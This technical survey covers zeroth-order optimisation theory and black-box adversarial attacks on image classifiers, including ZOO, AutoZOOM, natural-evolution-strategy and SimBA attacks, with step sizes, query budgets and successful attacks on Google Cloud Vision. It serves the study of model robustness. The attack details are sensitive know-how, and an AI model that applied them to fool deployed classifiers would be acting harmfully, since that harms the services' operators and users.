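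Nobody has a method that reaches d/√k with single measurements on convex functions in general. Most of the work concerns a harder version of the problem, bandit convex optimisation, in which an opponent may change the function every round. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over n rounds minus that of the best fixed choice. The 2005 method of Flaxman and colleagues had regret that grew faster than √n. In 2016 Hazan and Li found the first algorithm with regret of order √n, but that regret depended exponentially on d. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the dependence to d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm uses each function value to estimate both the gradient and the curvature of a smoothed function, and reshapes the distribution of its random perturbations accordingly. Rajaraman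 and Han had proved a lower bound of d^(4/3)√n earlier that year, so a gap of d^(1/6) remains.

Dividing the regret by n gives the average excess loss per round, so an error of ε takes about d³/ε² rounds, or 2.9 trillion for the small colour image. The theory of single measurements is nearly complete, and the number of rounds needed is discouragingly large.

### The same rate at a corner

For functions with corners, Duchi and colleagues moved the base point by a random amount and then took a difference over a much shorter distance, so that the two points would rarely straddle a corner. This nearly matched the rate for smooth functions, but the squared length of the gradient estimate kept an extra factor of log d that they didn't know how to remove.

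Shamir (2017), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, removed it by measuring on both sides of the point. For a direction u of length one, his estimate is

d · [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] / (2μ) · u

At the corner of ‖x‖, f(x + μu) and f(x − μu) are equal, so the estimate is zero. For other functions, the argument uses the fact that a Lipschitz function is almost constant over most of a high-dimensional sphere. As u varies over the unit sphere, f(x + μu) changes at a rate of at most μL, so it typically lies within about μL/√d of its average. The value at x − μu lies equally close to the same average, because −u has the same distribution as u, so their difference is also about μL/√d. Multiplying by d/(2μ) gives an estimate of length around L√d, whose square is of order dL². The one-sided difference subtracts f(x) instead, which can lie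 as far as μL from that average, as it does at the corner of ‖x‖.

With this estimate, ordinary gradient steps reach an error of order √(d/k) after k steps, whether or not the function has corners, so an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² steps of two queries each. Shamir's proof takes a couple of pages, much less than the analysis it replaced.

Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag (2026), in *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing*, kept Gaussian smoothing but estimated the smoothed function's gradient one variable at a time. They move that variable up and down by a random distance, shift all the others by Gaussian noise, and take the difference between the two function values. They proved that the average squared length of the full estimate is at most 4L²d/π, compared with a bound of L²(d + 4)² for the usual Gaussian estimate. The number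 of steps falls from order d²/ε² to d/ε², but each step needs two function values per variable, so steps and queries have to be counted separately.

But every step now measures all d components, at two queries each, so the total stays at order d²/ε², as the paper's table of results shows. In the example that would be about 1.9 billion queries, where Shamir's method needs the same order of steps and about 614,000 queries. The new estimator makes most sense when the steps take a lot of computation beyond the queries, for instance when each one ends with a projection onto a complicated set of allowed points. It may also do better than its guarantee where the function is smooth, because each component then measures its own slope and the estimate's squared length averages only about 4/π times that of the gradient.

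### Exact values

The lower bound of Duchi and colleagues depends on random samples. If the function is fixed and every query returns its exact value, a method might do far better, because each value can depend on all d variables and the method could combine several values. Until July 2026 the best lower bound for such methods was the one for methods that see gradients, about 1/ε² or d queries, whichever is smaller. Nobody had shown that methods using only function values need more queries than methods that see gradients.

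Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* that, up to logarithmic factors, any method needs at least d/ε² or d² queries, whichever is smaller. This holds even if the method chooses its queries at random and adapts them to earlier answers. Their proof uses functions that are each the maximum of many random linear functions. To reach a low value, a method has to lower all of the linear functions together, but each query returns only the value of the highest one at that point and gives little information about the rest.

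Existing methods match both parts of the bound. Shamir's random-direction method takes on the order of d/ε² queries, and a method that Protasov published in 1996 takes about d² log(d) log(1/ε). For the small colour image, Shamir's method needs fewer queries at ε = 0.1, on the order of 307,000 against more than 170 million for Protasov's. At ε = 0.001, Protasov's method needs fewer, roughly 520 million against 3.1 billion.

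*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) independently proves the d² part for deterministic methods, at an accuracy of order 1/√d. Kerger credits the solution to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and verified it with the proof checker Lean.

### Fresh noise and very smooth functions

Kiefer and Wolfowitz's fertiliser plots fit neither of these models. Each measurement there has its own error, so a second one does not cancel the noise in the first, and μ cannot be very small. If the function is very smooth, an estimator can combine differences taken at several distances so that the errors from curvature cancel. This allows a larger μ, which reduces the noise in the gradient estimate.

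Two papers from October 2026 worked out exactly how much this helps when the function is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. They grade smoothness by an order β. At order 2 the gradient changes at a bounded rate, at order 3 the curvature does, and so on upwards. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, proved that for every fixed β above 2 the number of queries needed is of order

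d² / ε^(β/(β − 1))

Extra smoothness therefore improves the dependence on the accuracy ε but does not change the d² factor. With d = 3,072, ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, the formula gives 9.4 billion queries at smoothness order β = 3 and 3.0 billion at β = 5. The count never falls below d²/ε, or 944 million, however smooth the function is. Earlier lower bounds had allowed the power of d to drop towards 1 as β grew. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work on this paper.

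The proof uses a round, bowl-shaped function with a slight tilt added inside a small ball at the bottom. The tilt has the same size in every variable, but its sign in each is random. Outside the ball all the possible functions are identical, so queries there give no information about the signs. A query inside the ball can be sensitive to one sign or slightly sensitive to many, but it gives only order 1/d information about all of them together. Finding each of the d signs takes a fixed amount of information, so the number of queries needed is of order d².

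Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, reached the same d², but showed that a stronger smoothness condition lowers the power of d to between 3/2 and 5/3. The usual condition limits how fast the highest derivative can change along the worst direction, while the stronger one limits the change in all the coefficients of that derivative taken together. They also showed that a method can send its queries in parallel batches, and that the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For functions that are convex but not strongly convex, their lower bound at high accuracy is d^(5/2)/ε², while the best methods still take about d³/ε².

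Structure can reduce the number of measurements further. Akhavan and Tsybakov showed in 2025 that for a sum of d functions of one variable each, the number grows with d as d^(β/(β − 1)), and the exponent approaches 1 for very smooth functions. The lower bounds in all these papers are for the worst function in a class. The hard examples spread their slope evenly over all the variables in a random pattern, and real objectives may be very different.

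### The assumptions and neural networks

The error of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights. Swapping two units within a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so each best setting of the weights gives another that is equally good. If the error were convex, the point halfway between the two settings would be just as good, but there the two units are identical and the network generally does worse. The score of a class is not a convex function of the pixels either. The proofs use convexity to show that a step against the gradient brings the search closer to the minimum on average. Without it, the search may settle at a different local minimum, and the proofs give only a weaker guarantee, that the search reaches a point where the gradient is small. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) concerns the number of queries this takes,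 which is of order d/ε⁴ for smooth functions measured on random samples, where ε is now the length of the gradient.

The Lipschitz condition is more likely to hold for pixels than for weights. Common classifiers are Lipschitz in their pixels, but the constant is usually unknown. Simple estimates multiply together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and they tend to be far too large. Classifiers often have no Lipschitz constant in their weights. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the slope in the first weight is proportional to the second, which can grow without limit.

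Not knowing a constant has a limited effect, because the constant enters mainly through the step size. Duchi and colleagues showed that if the step size is wrong by some factor, the guaranteed error grows by at most about the same factor. A tenfold mistake can then require a hundred times as many steps to reach the same error, so it is worth trying several step sizes.

The easiest requirement to meet is that both measurements use the same random sample. Someone attacking a classifier perturbs one fixed image, and a deterministic network has no noise to cancel. Someone training a network can run the same batch of examples through both versions of the weights, provided that any random choices inside the network, such as which units to switch off, are also the same. The requirement fails when a service adds random noise to its scores or a language model samples its answers. The guarantees for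 two measurements then no longer apply, and under the theory for fresh noise even strongly convex functions need d² queries.

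## The 2017 attack that estimated an image classifier's gradient

Anyone who can send images to a classifier and read its scores can measure how each pixel value affects those scores. In *ZOO* (short for zeroth-order optimisation), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used the scores to estimate the classifier's gradient and attack it. On small images, their attack fooled the classifier almost as often as one with access to the weights, and added about as little noise. Most earlier black-box attackers had trained a substitute model, which ZOO does not need.

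### Attacking a copy

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked classifiers that returned only labels. For one test, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, used the target classifier to label them, and trained a small network, the substitute model, on the results. They then used the substitute's gradient to shift every pixel of each image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most affected the score of the image's label. The target labelled the shifted images too, and they trained the substitute again on the doubled collection.

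After six rounds, Papernot and colleagues had 6,400 images and a substitute that recognised only 67% of standard test digits. The attack still worked, because a substitute only needs roughly the same boundaries between classes as the target. They used the substitute's gradients to change each pixel value by up to 0.3, then sent the results to the target, a network that the online service MetaMind had trained for them. The target misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. When they started from 150 digits of a standard dataset instead, it misclassified 84.24%.

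The attack fails when adversarial examples don't transfer from the substitute to the target. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured transfer between five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Untargeted examples made for one network transferred well, and the others classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Targeted examples almost never transferred, and a second network gave the attacker's chosen class at most 4% of the time. The gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles, so noise that pushed one network towards a class did little to push another there. Examples made to fool four networks at once got the chosen class from the fifth 11% to 46% of the time, but with heavier noise.

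Researchers have since designed methods specifically for targeted transfer, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) finds that they generally beat untargeted methods. But *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks, like most black-box attacks, are not guaranteed to succeed.

ZOO was not the first attack to work without a substitute model. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan searched for a few pixels that lowered the score of the correct class when changed, and fooled ImageNet classifiers by changing about 0.5% of the pixels on average. ZOO introduced the method of estimating slopes and descending along them. *Prior Convictions* (2018) credits Chen and colleagues with the first black-box attack to use finite differences in this basic form.

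### The function to minimise

Chen and colleagues started from one of the strongest white-box attacks of the time, which Carlini and Wagner had described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x)

where x₀ is the original image, x is the altered one, f measures how far the classifier is from the wrong answer, and the constant c sets how much that matters compared with the size of the change. For a targeted attack on class t, Chen and colleagues used

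f(x) = max{log F_r(x) − log F_t(x), −κ}

Here F_t is the score of the target class and F_r is the highest score among all the other classes. The constant κ is the margin by which the target must win, and the attack sets it to zero. The classifier scored one test image, a bagel, at 97.0% for "bagel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano". If the target is the piano, f starts at ln(0.97/0.000006), or about 12, and reaches 0 when the piano's score equals the highest score among the other classes. An untargeted attack uses the log score of the original class minus the highest log score among the others.

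Chen and colleagues took logs because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, which drowns out changes in the rest. There is also an exact reason. The last layer of a classifier computes a raw number Z for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The log of a probability is therefore its logit minus the log of that sum. The sum is the same for every class, so it cancels:

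log F_r − log F_t = Z_r − Z_t

Carlini and Wagner had used the right-hand side, which they read from inside the network. Anyone who receives all the probabilities to enough digits can compute the same number without access to the network's internals.

In their experiments on handwritten digits, attacks using a loss built on logits succeeded every time. With the same loss built on raw probabilities, without logs, 44% to 74% of attacks on an average target class succeeded, depending on how they kept the pixel values in range. They found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The gradient of a loss built on probabilities averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the adversarial one, so no single value of c worked at every point between them.

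The flat start is even worse for finite differences. With a slope of 2⁻²⁰, the loss at two points 0.0002 apart differs by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computed difference would usually be zero. The log version avoids this. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a loss of this type as widely used in score-based attacks.

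The loss has a corner wherever the highest-scoring rival class changes, because the slope then comes from a different score. It has another where the target class takes the lead and the loss stops falling at zero. The search tends towards this second corner, since an image with any lead to spare could move back towards the original and still fool the classifier. If the slope is 4 on one side and 0 on the other, a two-sided difference centred on the corner gives 2, which matches neither slope but is still usable.

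If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is left unchanged, and if c is too large, the search adds more noise than it needs to reach the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner recommended the smallest value that succeeds, and Chen and colleagues looked for it with up to nine rounds of binary search on small images. On ImageNet this took too many evaluations, so they fixed c at 10.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel value x as (1 + tanh w)/2, which lies in that range for any w, and searched over w. This fails on black-and-white digits, whose pixels are mostly near 0 or 1. A small change in w changes x by about 2x(1 − x) times as much, a factor of 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.002 for one at 0.001, so the differences became too small to measure. For digits, Chen and colleagues instead searched over the pixel values directly and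 set any that left the range to the nearest limit.

### One pixel value at a time

ZOO picks single variables at random instead of using the random directions of the two-point estimator. A variable is one colour value of one pixel, and ZOO measures the slope in each one it picks with a two-sided difference at μ = 0.0001.

The network Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 268,203. Estimating one full gradient takes two queries per variable, or 536,406 in total. The graphics card used in the paper ran about 320 queries a second, so one step of gradient descent would take about 28 minutes, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of steps. ZOO therefore uses 256 queries per iteration to measure the slopes for 128 variables, updates those variables together and then draws another 128.

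In theory this takes no fewer queries than using random directions, but it lets the attacker choose which variables to try and keep a separate history for each.

The histories are what Adam uses. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that is popular for training networks, and it keeps two running averages for every variable, one of its slopes and one of its squared slopes. Each update is

step = −η · (average slope) / √(average squared slope)

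where η is the step size, and a correction makes up for the averages starting at zero. The first time ZOO visits a variable, the corrected averages are just g and g², so the step is η in the direction opposite to the sign of g. The size of the slope drops out completely. On later visits, a variable whose slopes agree keeps moving by about η, while one whose slopes keep changing sign slows down. This fits a remark by Chen and colleagues that a successful attack rarely needs accurate slopes. A well-known white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses only their signs.

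They also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to estimate how far away the lowest point is. The curvature in variable i is approximately

[f(x + μeᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − μeᵢ)] / μ²

where eᵢ changes variable i alone. It needs only one extra query per iteration, for f(x), which all 128 variables share. Where the curvature comes out negative, the method takes an ordinary gradient step.

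Newton's method was usually slower than Adam and left more distortion, 36% more in targeted attacks on small colour photographs. Rounding may be partly responsible. When f is about 12, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are 10⁻⁶ apart, which alone can cause an error of about 0.005 in the slope and more than 100 in the curvature, where the divisor is 10⁻⁸. However, the notes to the published code, IBM's *ZOO Attack*, describe Newton's method as more stable close to the solution.

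### Searching a smaller space

Even at 128 variables per iteration, the attack would need about 2,100 iterations to visit every variable of an Inception-v3 image once. Chen and colleagues reduced the work in three ways.

The most important was to search for the noise at low resolution. They optimised a noise image of 32 × 32 × 3 values, enlarged it to 299 × 299 by smooth interpolation and added it to the original photograph. This reduced the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072. Each variable controls a soft-edged patch of neighbouring pixels, and its slope is a weighted sum of those pixels' slopes. If the pixels' slopes mostly have the same sign, they add up, and a single pair of queries finds a useful change to the whole patch. If the signs are mixed, the slopes cancel, and the smaller space may contain no successful attack.

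Gradual enlargement deals with that case. When the loss stops falling noticeably, the search enlarges the current noise to a finer grid and continues from there. For the bagel, Chen and colleagues moved to 64 × 64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128 × 128 at iteration 10,000:

| Iterations | Noise grid | Variables | Queries | Average visits per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 512,000 | 83 |
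| 2,001 to 10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 2,048,000 | 83 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 2,560,000 | 26 |

With the same 5.12 million queries spread over the full-size image, each variable would get fewer than ten visits.

The other saving came from picking important variables more often. Pixels near the edge of a photograph usually matter less than those on the main object, and the noise found so far shows where the classifier is sensitive. ZOO divides the noise into regions, finds the largest change in each, and picks each variable with probability proportional to that change. It does this only on the finer grids, since the 32 × 32 grid is small enough to search evenly.

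### Small images

The first tests used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with 784 pixel values each, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Both have ten classes. Chen and colleagues attacked the two networks that Carlini and Wagner had used. For targeted attacks they took 100 images from each collection and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. For untargeted attacks they took 200 images. On images this small they used neither the low-resolution noise nor the importance sampling.

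| Attack | White-box success | ZOO success | Best substitute success | White-box distortion | ZOO distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 40.6% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 26.7% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 76.1% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 11.5% | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Distortion is the average distance ‖x − x₀‖ over successful attacks. ZOO took 1.4 to 4 minutes per image, compared with 10 to 32 seconds for the white-box attack.

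The match with the white-box attack is the most reliable part of this result. Both methods minimise nearly the same function on the same networks, so the match shows that estimated gradients were good enough to replace true ones.

ZOO's lead over substitute attacks is harder to judge because its size depends on whose substitute it is compared with. Chen and colleagues gave their substitute the same architecture as the target, which should have helped it. Yet on MNIST it fooled the target at most 40.6% of the time, even with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel value, whereas Papernot and colleagues had reached 84.24% with changes of up to 0.3. However, Papernot and colleagues attacked a weaker classifier, hosted by MetaMind, with an accuracy of about 95% against 99.5% for Chen and colleagues' target.

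The substitute attack needs only the classifier's labels, whereas ZOO needs its scores. With the settings Chen and colleagues chose, training the substitute takes 150 × 2⁵ = 4,800 queries, after which the attacker can alter any number of images without sending another query until the final attempt. ZOO has to start its queries again for every image.

### Inception-v3 and the bagel

For Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues took 150 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They ran the untargeted attack on the 32 × 32 × 3 grid for at most 1,500 iterations per image, which took about 20 minutes. That limit amounts to 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of the images, compared with 100% for the white-box attack, and its average distortion was about three times as large (1.20 against 0.37). The distortion is still very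 small, because a distance of 1.2 spread evenly over 268,203 values changes each by 0.0023, or about 0.6 of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

They gave no figures for a substitute here, but argued that it would have to be about as large as Inception-v3 and would need an impractical amount of generated training data. An attacker can instead use publicly available networks, as Liu and colleagues did in 2016 to attack unseen ImageNet networks. Their targeted noise averaged about 30 brightness steps, compared with 1.7 for ZOO's noise on the bagel, but they made it without querying the target, while ZOO sent millions of queries.

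The bagel was the one targeted attack on Inception-v3 that Chen and colleagues described in detail. They picked it because the untargeted attack had failed on it, and made the task harder by choosing the unlikely grand piano as the target. The run of 20,000 iterations took about 260 minutes. They repeated it with one technique switched off at a time:

| Version | First success at iteration | Final distortion | Final loss |
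|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 15,227 | 3.43 | 11.7 |
| No gradual enlargement | never | – | 62.4 |
| No importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 | 13.2 |
| No reset of Adam | 15,227 | 3.48 | 12.1 |

The attack resets Adam's running averages when it first succeeds, so that the search can turn to reducing the noise. On the finest grid, each variable is updated about once every 384 iterations, and the running average of its slopes covers roughly the last ten updates. Without the reset, that average would keep pushing the image towards the piano label for thousands of iterations after the first success.

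Gradual enlargement clearly mattered for this image. With c = 10 the loss started at about 120, and without enlargement it had fallen only halfway by the end. The evidence for importance sampling is weaker. With it, the first success came 2,176 iterations earlier, a saving of about 557,000 queries. But ZOO picks its variables at random, and with one image and one reported run per version, some of that gain could be chance. This experiment doesn't show how much either technique helps on a typical photograph.

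The attack also counted as a success even though the classifier had little confidence in its final answer. It gave "grand piano" just over 0.6% and "bagel" about 0.6%, with the remaining 98.8% or so spread over 998 other classes. The piano was in first place, as the loss with κ = 0 required, but a system that ignored answers below 50% confidence would have ignored this one. A larger κ would require a bigger lead, which would take more noise and more queries.

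Chen and colleagues attacked only networks without defences. They described adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, as promising, but they did not attack a network trained that way. They also ran every target on their own computers, where they could feed it any real number as a pixel value. A service that accepts ordinary image files rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255, or about 0.0039. A probe of 0.0001 is 39 times smaller, so rounding would normally remove it and both queries would return the same scores. An attacker would have to use a much larger μ, which would make the slope estimate less accurate.

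### Counting the queries

The paper's result tables give success rates, distortions, running times and iterations, but not the total number of queries. Time is the natural measure when the attack runs on one's own graphics card, but queries matter more against a service that charges for each image or looks out for customers who send thousands of near-identical ones.

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), who included four of ZOO's five authors, counted the queries in *AutoZOOM*. They ran ZOO with low-resolution noise on 50 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class and a limit of 20,000 iterations. It succeeded on 76% of them and needed 2.2 million queries on average to reach the first success. On small images, targeted attacks averaged between 10,000 and 36,000 queries, depending on the starting value of c. That is two to seven times as many queries for one image as the whole substitute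 took in the earlier comparison. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) likewise reports that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took on the order of millions of queries.

Later attacks needed far fewer queries. Tu and colleagues replaced the single-variable differences with differences along random directions, which cut the number of queries on ImageNet by more than 99%. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, found other ways to keep the number of queries from depending on the number of pixels. By 2026 the strongest score-based attacks could succeed with only dozens of queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

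## Random directions and fewer queries, 2017 to 2020s

Clarifai, which sells image classification, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. At that rate, the 2.2 million queries that ZOO averaged for a targeted attack on an ImageNet photograph would cost about $5,300. Researchers then began counting queries, and in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) judged attacks by how often they succeed, how many queries they take and how much they change the image. They warned that an attack can seem to need few queries only because it fails more often or changes the image more.

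### Pairs of Gaussian directions

Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin, who wrote the 2018 paper, replaced ZOO's one-variable differences with random directions. They took their estimator from natural evolution strategies, a family of methods that work on the smoothed function, the average of f over a cloud of random points. If p(θ) is the probability density of the cloud, then

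gradient of the average = average of f(θ) × gradient of log p(θ)

The gradients are with respect to x, the centre of the cloud. For a Gaussian cloud, each point is θ = x + μu, and log p(θ) is −‖θ − x‖²/(2μ²) plus a constant. Its gradient is (θ − x)/μ², or u/μ. The right-hand side is therefore the average of f(x + μu)u/μ, the one-point estimator. Ilyas and colleagues drew the points in opposite pairs, x + μu and x − μu, and averaging the two estimates in a pair gives the two-sided two-point estimator. Their method and the evolution strategies of Salimans and colleagues are therefore both zeroth-order optimisation, described in different terms.

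At each step of the attack, the attacker sends the classifier 50 noisy copies of the current image, made from 25 Gaussian directions and their opposites with μ = 0.001, and averages the resulting gradient estimates. The attacker then moves every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down by 0.01 according to the sign of its estimated slope, and clips any value that has moved more than 0.05 from the original.

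Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with the network Inception-v3, using a random target class and up to a million queries for each image. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

### Why a poor estimate is good enough

An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 values, so 25 random directions give very little information about the gradient. The average of b Gaussian estimates in d dimensions has a squared length about d/b times that of the gradient, and its inner product with the gradient is on average the gradient's squared length. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about √(b/d), which here is 0.01, so the estimate is within about half a degree of perpendicular to the gradient.

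The attack can still succeed because the limit on the change applies to each value separately. A step that moves all d values by 0.01 has a length of 0.01√d. About √(b/d) of that length is along the gradient, so each step moves the image about 0.01√b in that direction, regardless of d. Using only the signs of the estimate loses about a fifth of this, which leaves 0.04 per step. If the gradient kept its direction and no value reached its limit, 231 steps would move the image about 9 units along the gradient. For comparison, ZOO's difficult bagel attack ended with a total change of 3.43.

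The rest of each step is noise, but it hardly changes the scores because a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Changing every value by 0.05 moves the image a distance of 25.9, several times what a careful targeted attack needs, so the attack can succeed even if much of that distance is noise. An attack that has to keep the total distance small can tolerate less noise, so the dimension matters again.

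### A service that returns only some of the scores

Many services return scores for only the few most likely classes. The target class is usually not among them for the original photograph, so the attacker can't estimate the gradient of its score. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from a photograph of the target class instead.

The attack first clips every value in this photograph to within 0.5 of the original image. It then alternates between raising the target's score and tightening the limit by 0.001. If a step would push the target out of the list, the attack tries a smaller one. If even a very small step fails, it loosens the limit again and tightens more slowly. The image gradually becomes more like the original while keeping the target's label. With only the top label and its score available, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images and took a median of 49,624 queries,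 over four times as many as when all the scores were available. Ilyas and colleagues also considered services that return no scores.

In December 2017 they tried the method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. The service had thousands of labels but published no list of them, its scores were not probabilities, and the number of labels it returned varied from image to image. Starting from a picture of a dog, they produced a picture of two skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. No pixel value differed from the original photograph of the skiers by more than 0.1.

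That attack used one image and had no published query count. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) later estimated that it had taken about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries. This is in line with the ImageNet results, since the allowed change to the image was twice as large. By March 2019 Google had retrained the service, which no longer misclassified the image of the skiers.

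### Random directions on a coarse grid

AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, keeps ZOO's objective, which penalises total distortion, but estimates gradients differently. It uses a single random direction and a one-sided difference, so each step takes two queries instead of ZOO's 256. Once it finds an image that fools the classifier, it averages several directions to reduce the distortion, though Tu and colleagues found little benefit beyond four.

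AutoZOOM searches over far fewer variables than the image has pixel values, and a decoder turns them into a full-size change to the image. The decoder can enlarge a small noise image, as ZOO does, or it can be half of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Training the autoencoder takes no queries because it uses unrelated, unlabelled pictures. On ImageNet, both versions search over about 1.15% as many variables as there are pixel values, which matches ZOO's 32 × 32 × 3 grid.

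Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 photographs:

| Attack | Decoder | Success | Average queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | simple enlargement | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO | autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM | simple enlargement | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM | autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

Using random directions with the same decoder accounts for nearly all of the 99.4% reduction in queries from the first row to the last. The autoencoder adds little on ImageNet, but on small colour photographs it cut the number of queries from 624 to 259. Tu and colleagues recommended simple enlargement for most tests of a model's robustness because it requires no training.

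The size of the reduction is surprising, since in theory random directions have no such advantage over one-variable differences. Part of it probably comes from the step size. Both attacks used Adam with a step size of 0.002, and Adam moves each variable it updates by roughly that much. ZOO uses 256 queries to move 128 variables, while AutoZOOM moves all 3,072 with every two queries, so it changes the image much more for the same number of queries. AutoZOOM's average distortion at the first success was about three times ZOO's, which fits this explanation. A larger step size might have helped ZOO.

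AutoZOOM needed the small search space to attack ImageNet photographs. When Tu and colleagues let it search over all the pixels, it found no adversarial image within 200,000 queries. On smaller images, where there was less to compress, the coarse grid saved only 35% to 40% of the queries.

### Keeping whatever helps

SimBA, the attack Guo and colleagues proposed, fits in about 20 lines of code. It starts with a list of directions at right angles to each other, such as the individual colour values of the pixels. It picks one at random, adds 0.2 to the image along it and queries the classifier. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting 0.2, and if that fails too, it leaves the image unchanged. It then picks another direction, without reusing any.

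Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the image has moved exactly 0.2√T after T accepted changes, so 400 changes give a distance of 4. Each update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first sign tried was often right.

SimBA is a search and does not estimate a gradient, and its moves do not average to the gradient. It takes the same step whether the probability falls by 0.0001 or 0.1, whereas the two-point estimator would take a step a thousand times longer in the second case. Like other accept-if-better searches, SimBA therefore loses the information in the size of each change. However, it saves queries because a successful probe becomes the next image, while an estimator measures points close to the image and then discards them.

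The choice of directions matters more than the exact steps. Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA with smooth wave patterns taken from the discrete cosine transform. Either adding or subtracting the change lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the smooth patterns, compared with 73% of the single pixel values. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the network ResNet-50 as the target, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with smooth patterns. In targeted attacks, however, smooth patterns still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while pixels succeeded on all of them. ZOO's coarse grid also risks failing on some images.

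Guo and colleagues tested SimBA against Google Cloud Vision on 50 photographs, aiming to remove all three of each photograph's original top labels. The attack succeeded on about 70% of the photographs within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at Google's prices.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also keeps a change only if it helps. Each proposal recolours a square patch at a random position by the largest amount allowed, and the squares shrink as the search goes on. It doesn't estimate a gradient either, and it exploits the same loose per-value limit that makes rough Gaussian estimates good enough.

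### Using what the attacker already knows

The estimators above start from scratch at every step. *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, instead used two regularities in the gradients of image classifiers. Gradients at successive steps resemble each other, and within a gradient, so do the values at neighbouring pixels. Their attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with each new measurement. The method comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns from the reward of one choice at a time.

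Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples*, compared the bandit attack with the plain Gaussian method in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. The bandit attack used fewer queries (1,259 against 4,785) but succeeded on only 94% of images, while the Gaussian method succeeded on all of them.

The ZO-ADMM attack took 891 queries and had a 98% success rate. It splits the problem into two parts. The first keeps the change to the image small and within its limits, and has an exact solution that needs no queries. The second concerns the classifier's scores and uses random-direction estimates. A variant used Bayesian optimisation for the second part instead. On handwritten digits, this cut the average from 494 queries to 52, but success fell from 98.3% to 87% and the distortion nearly quadrupled.

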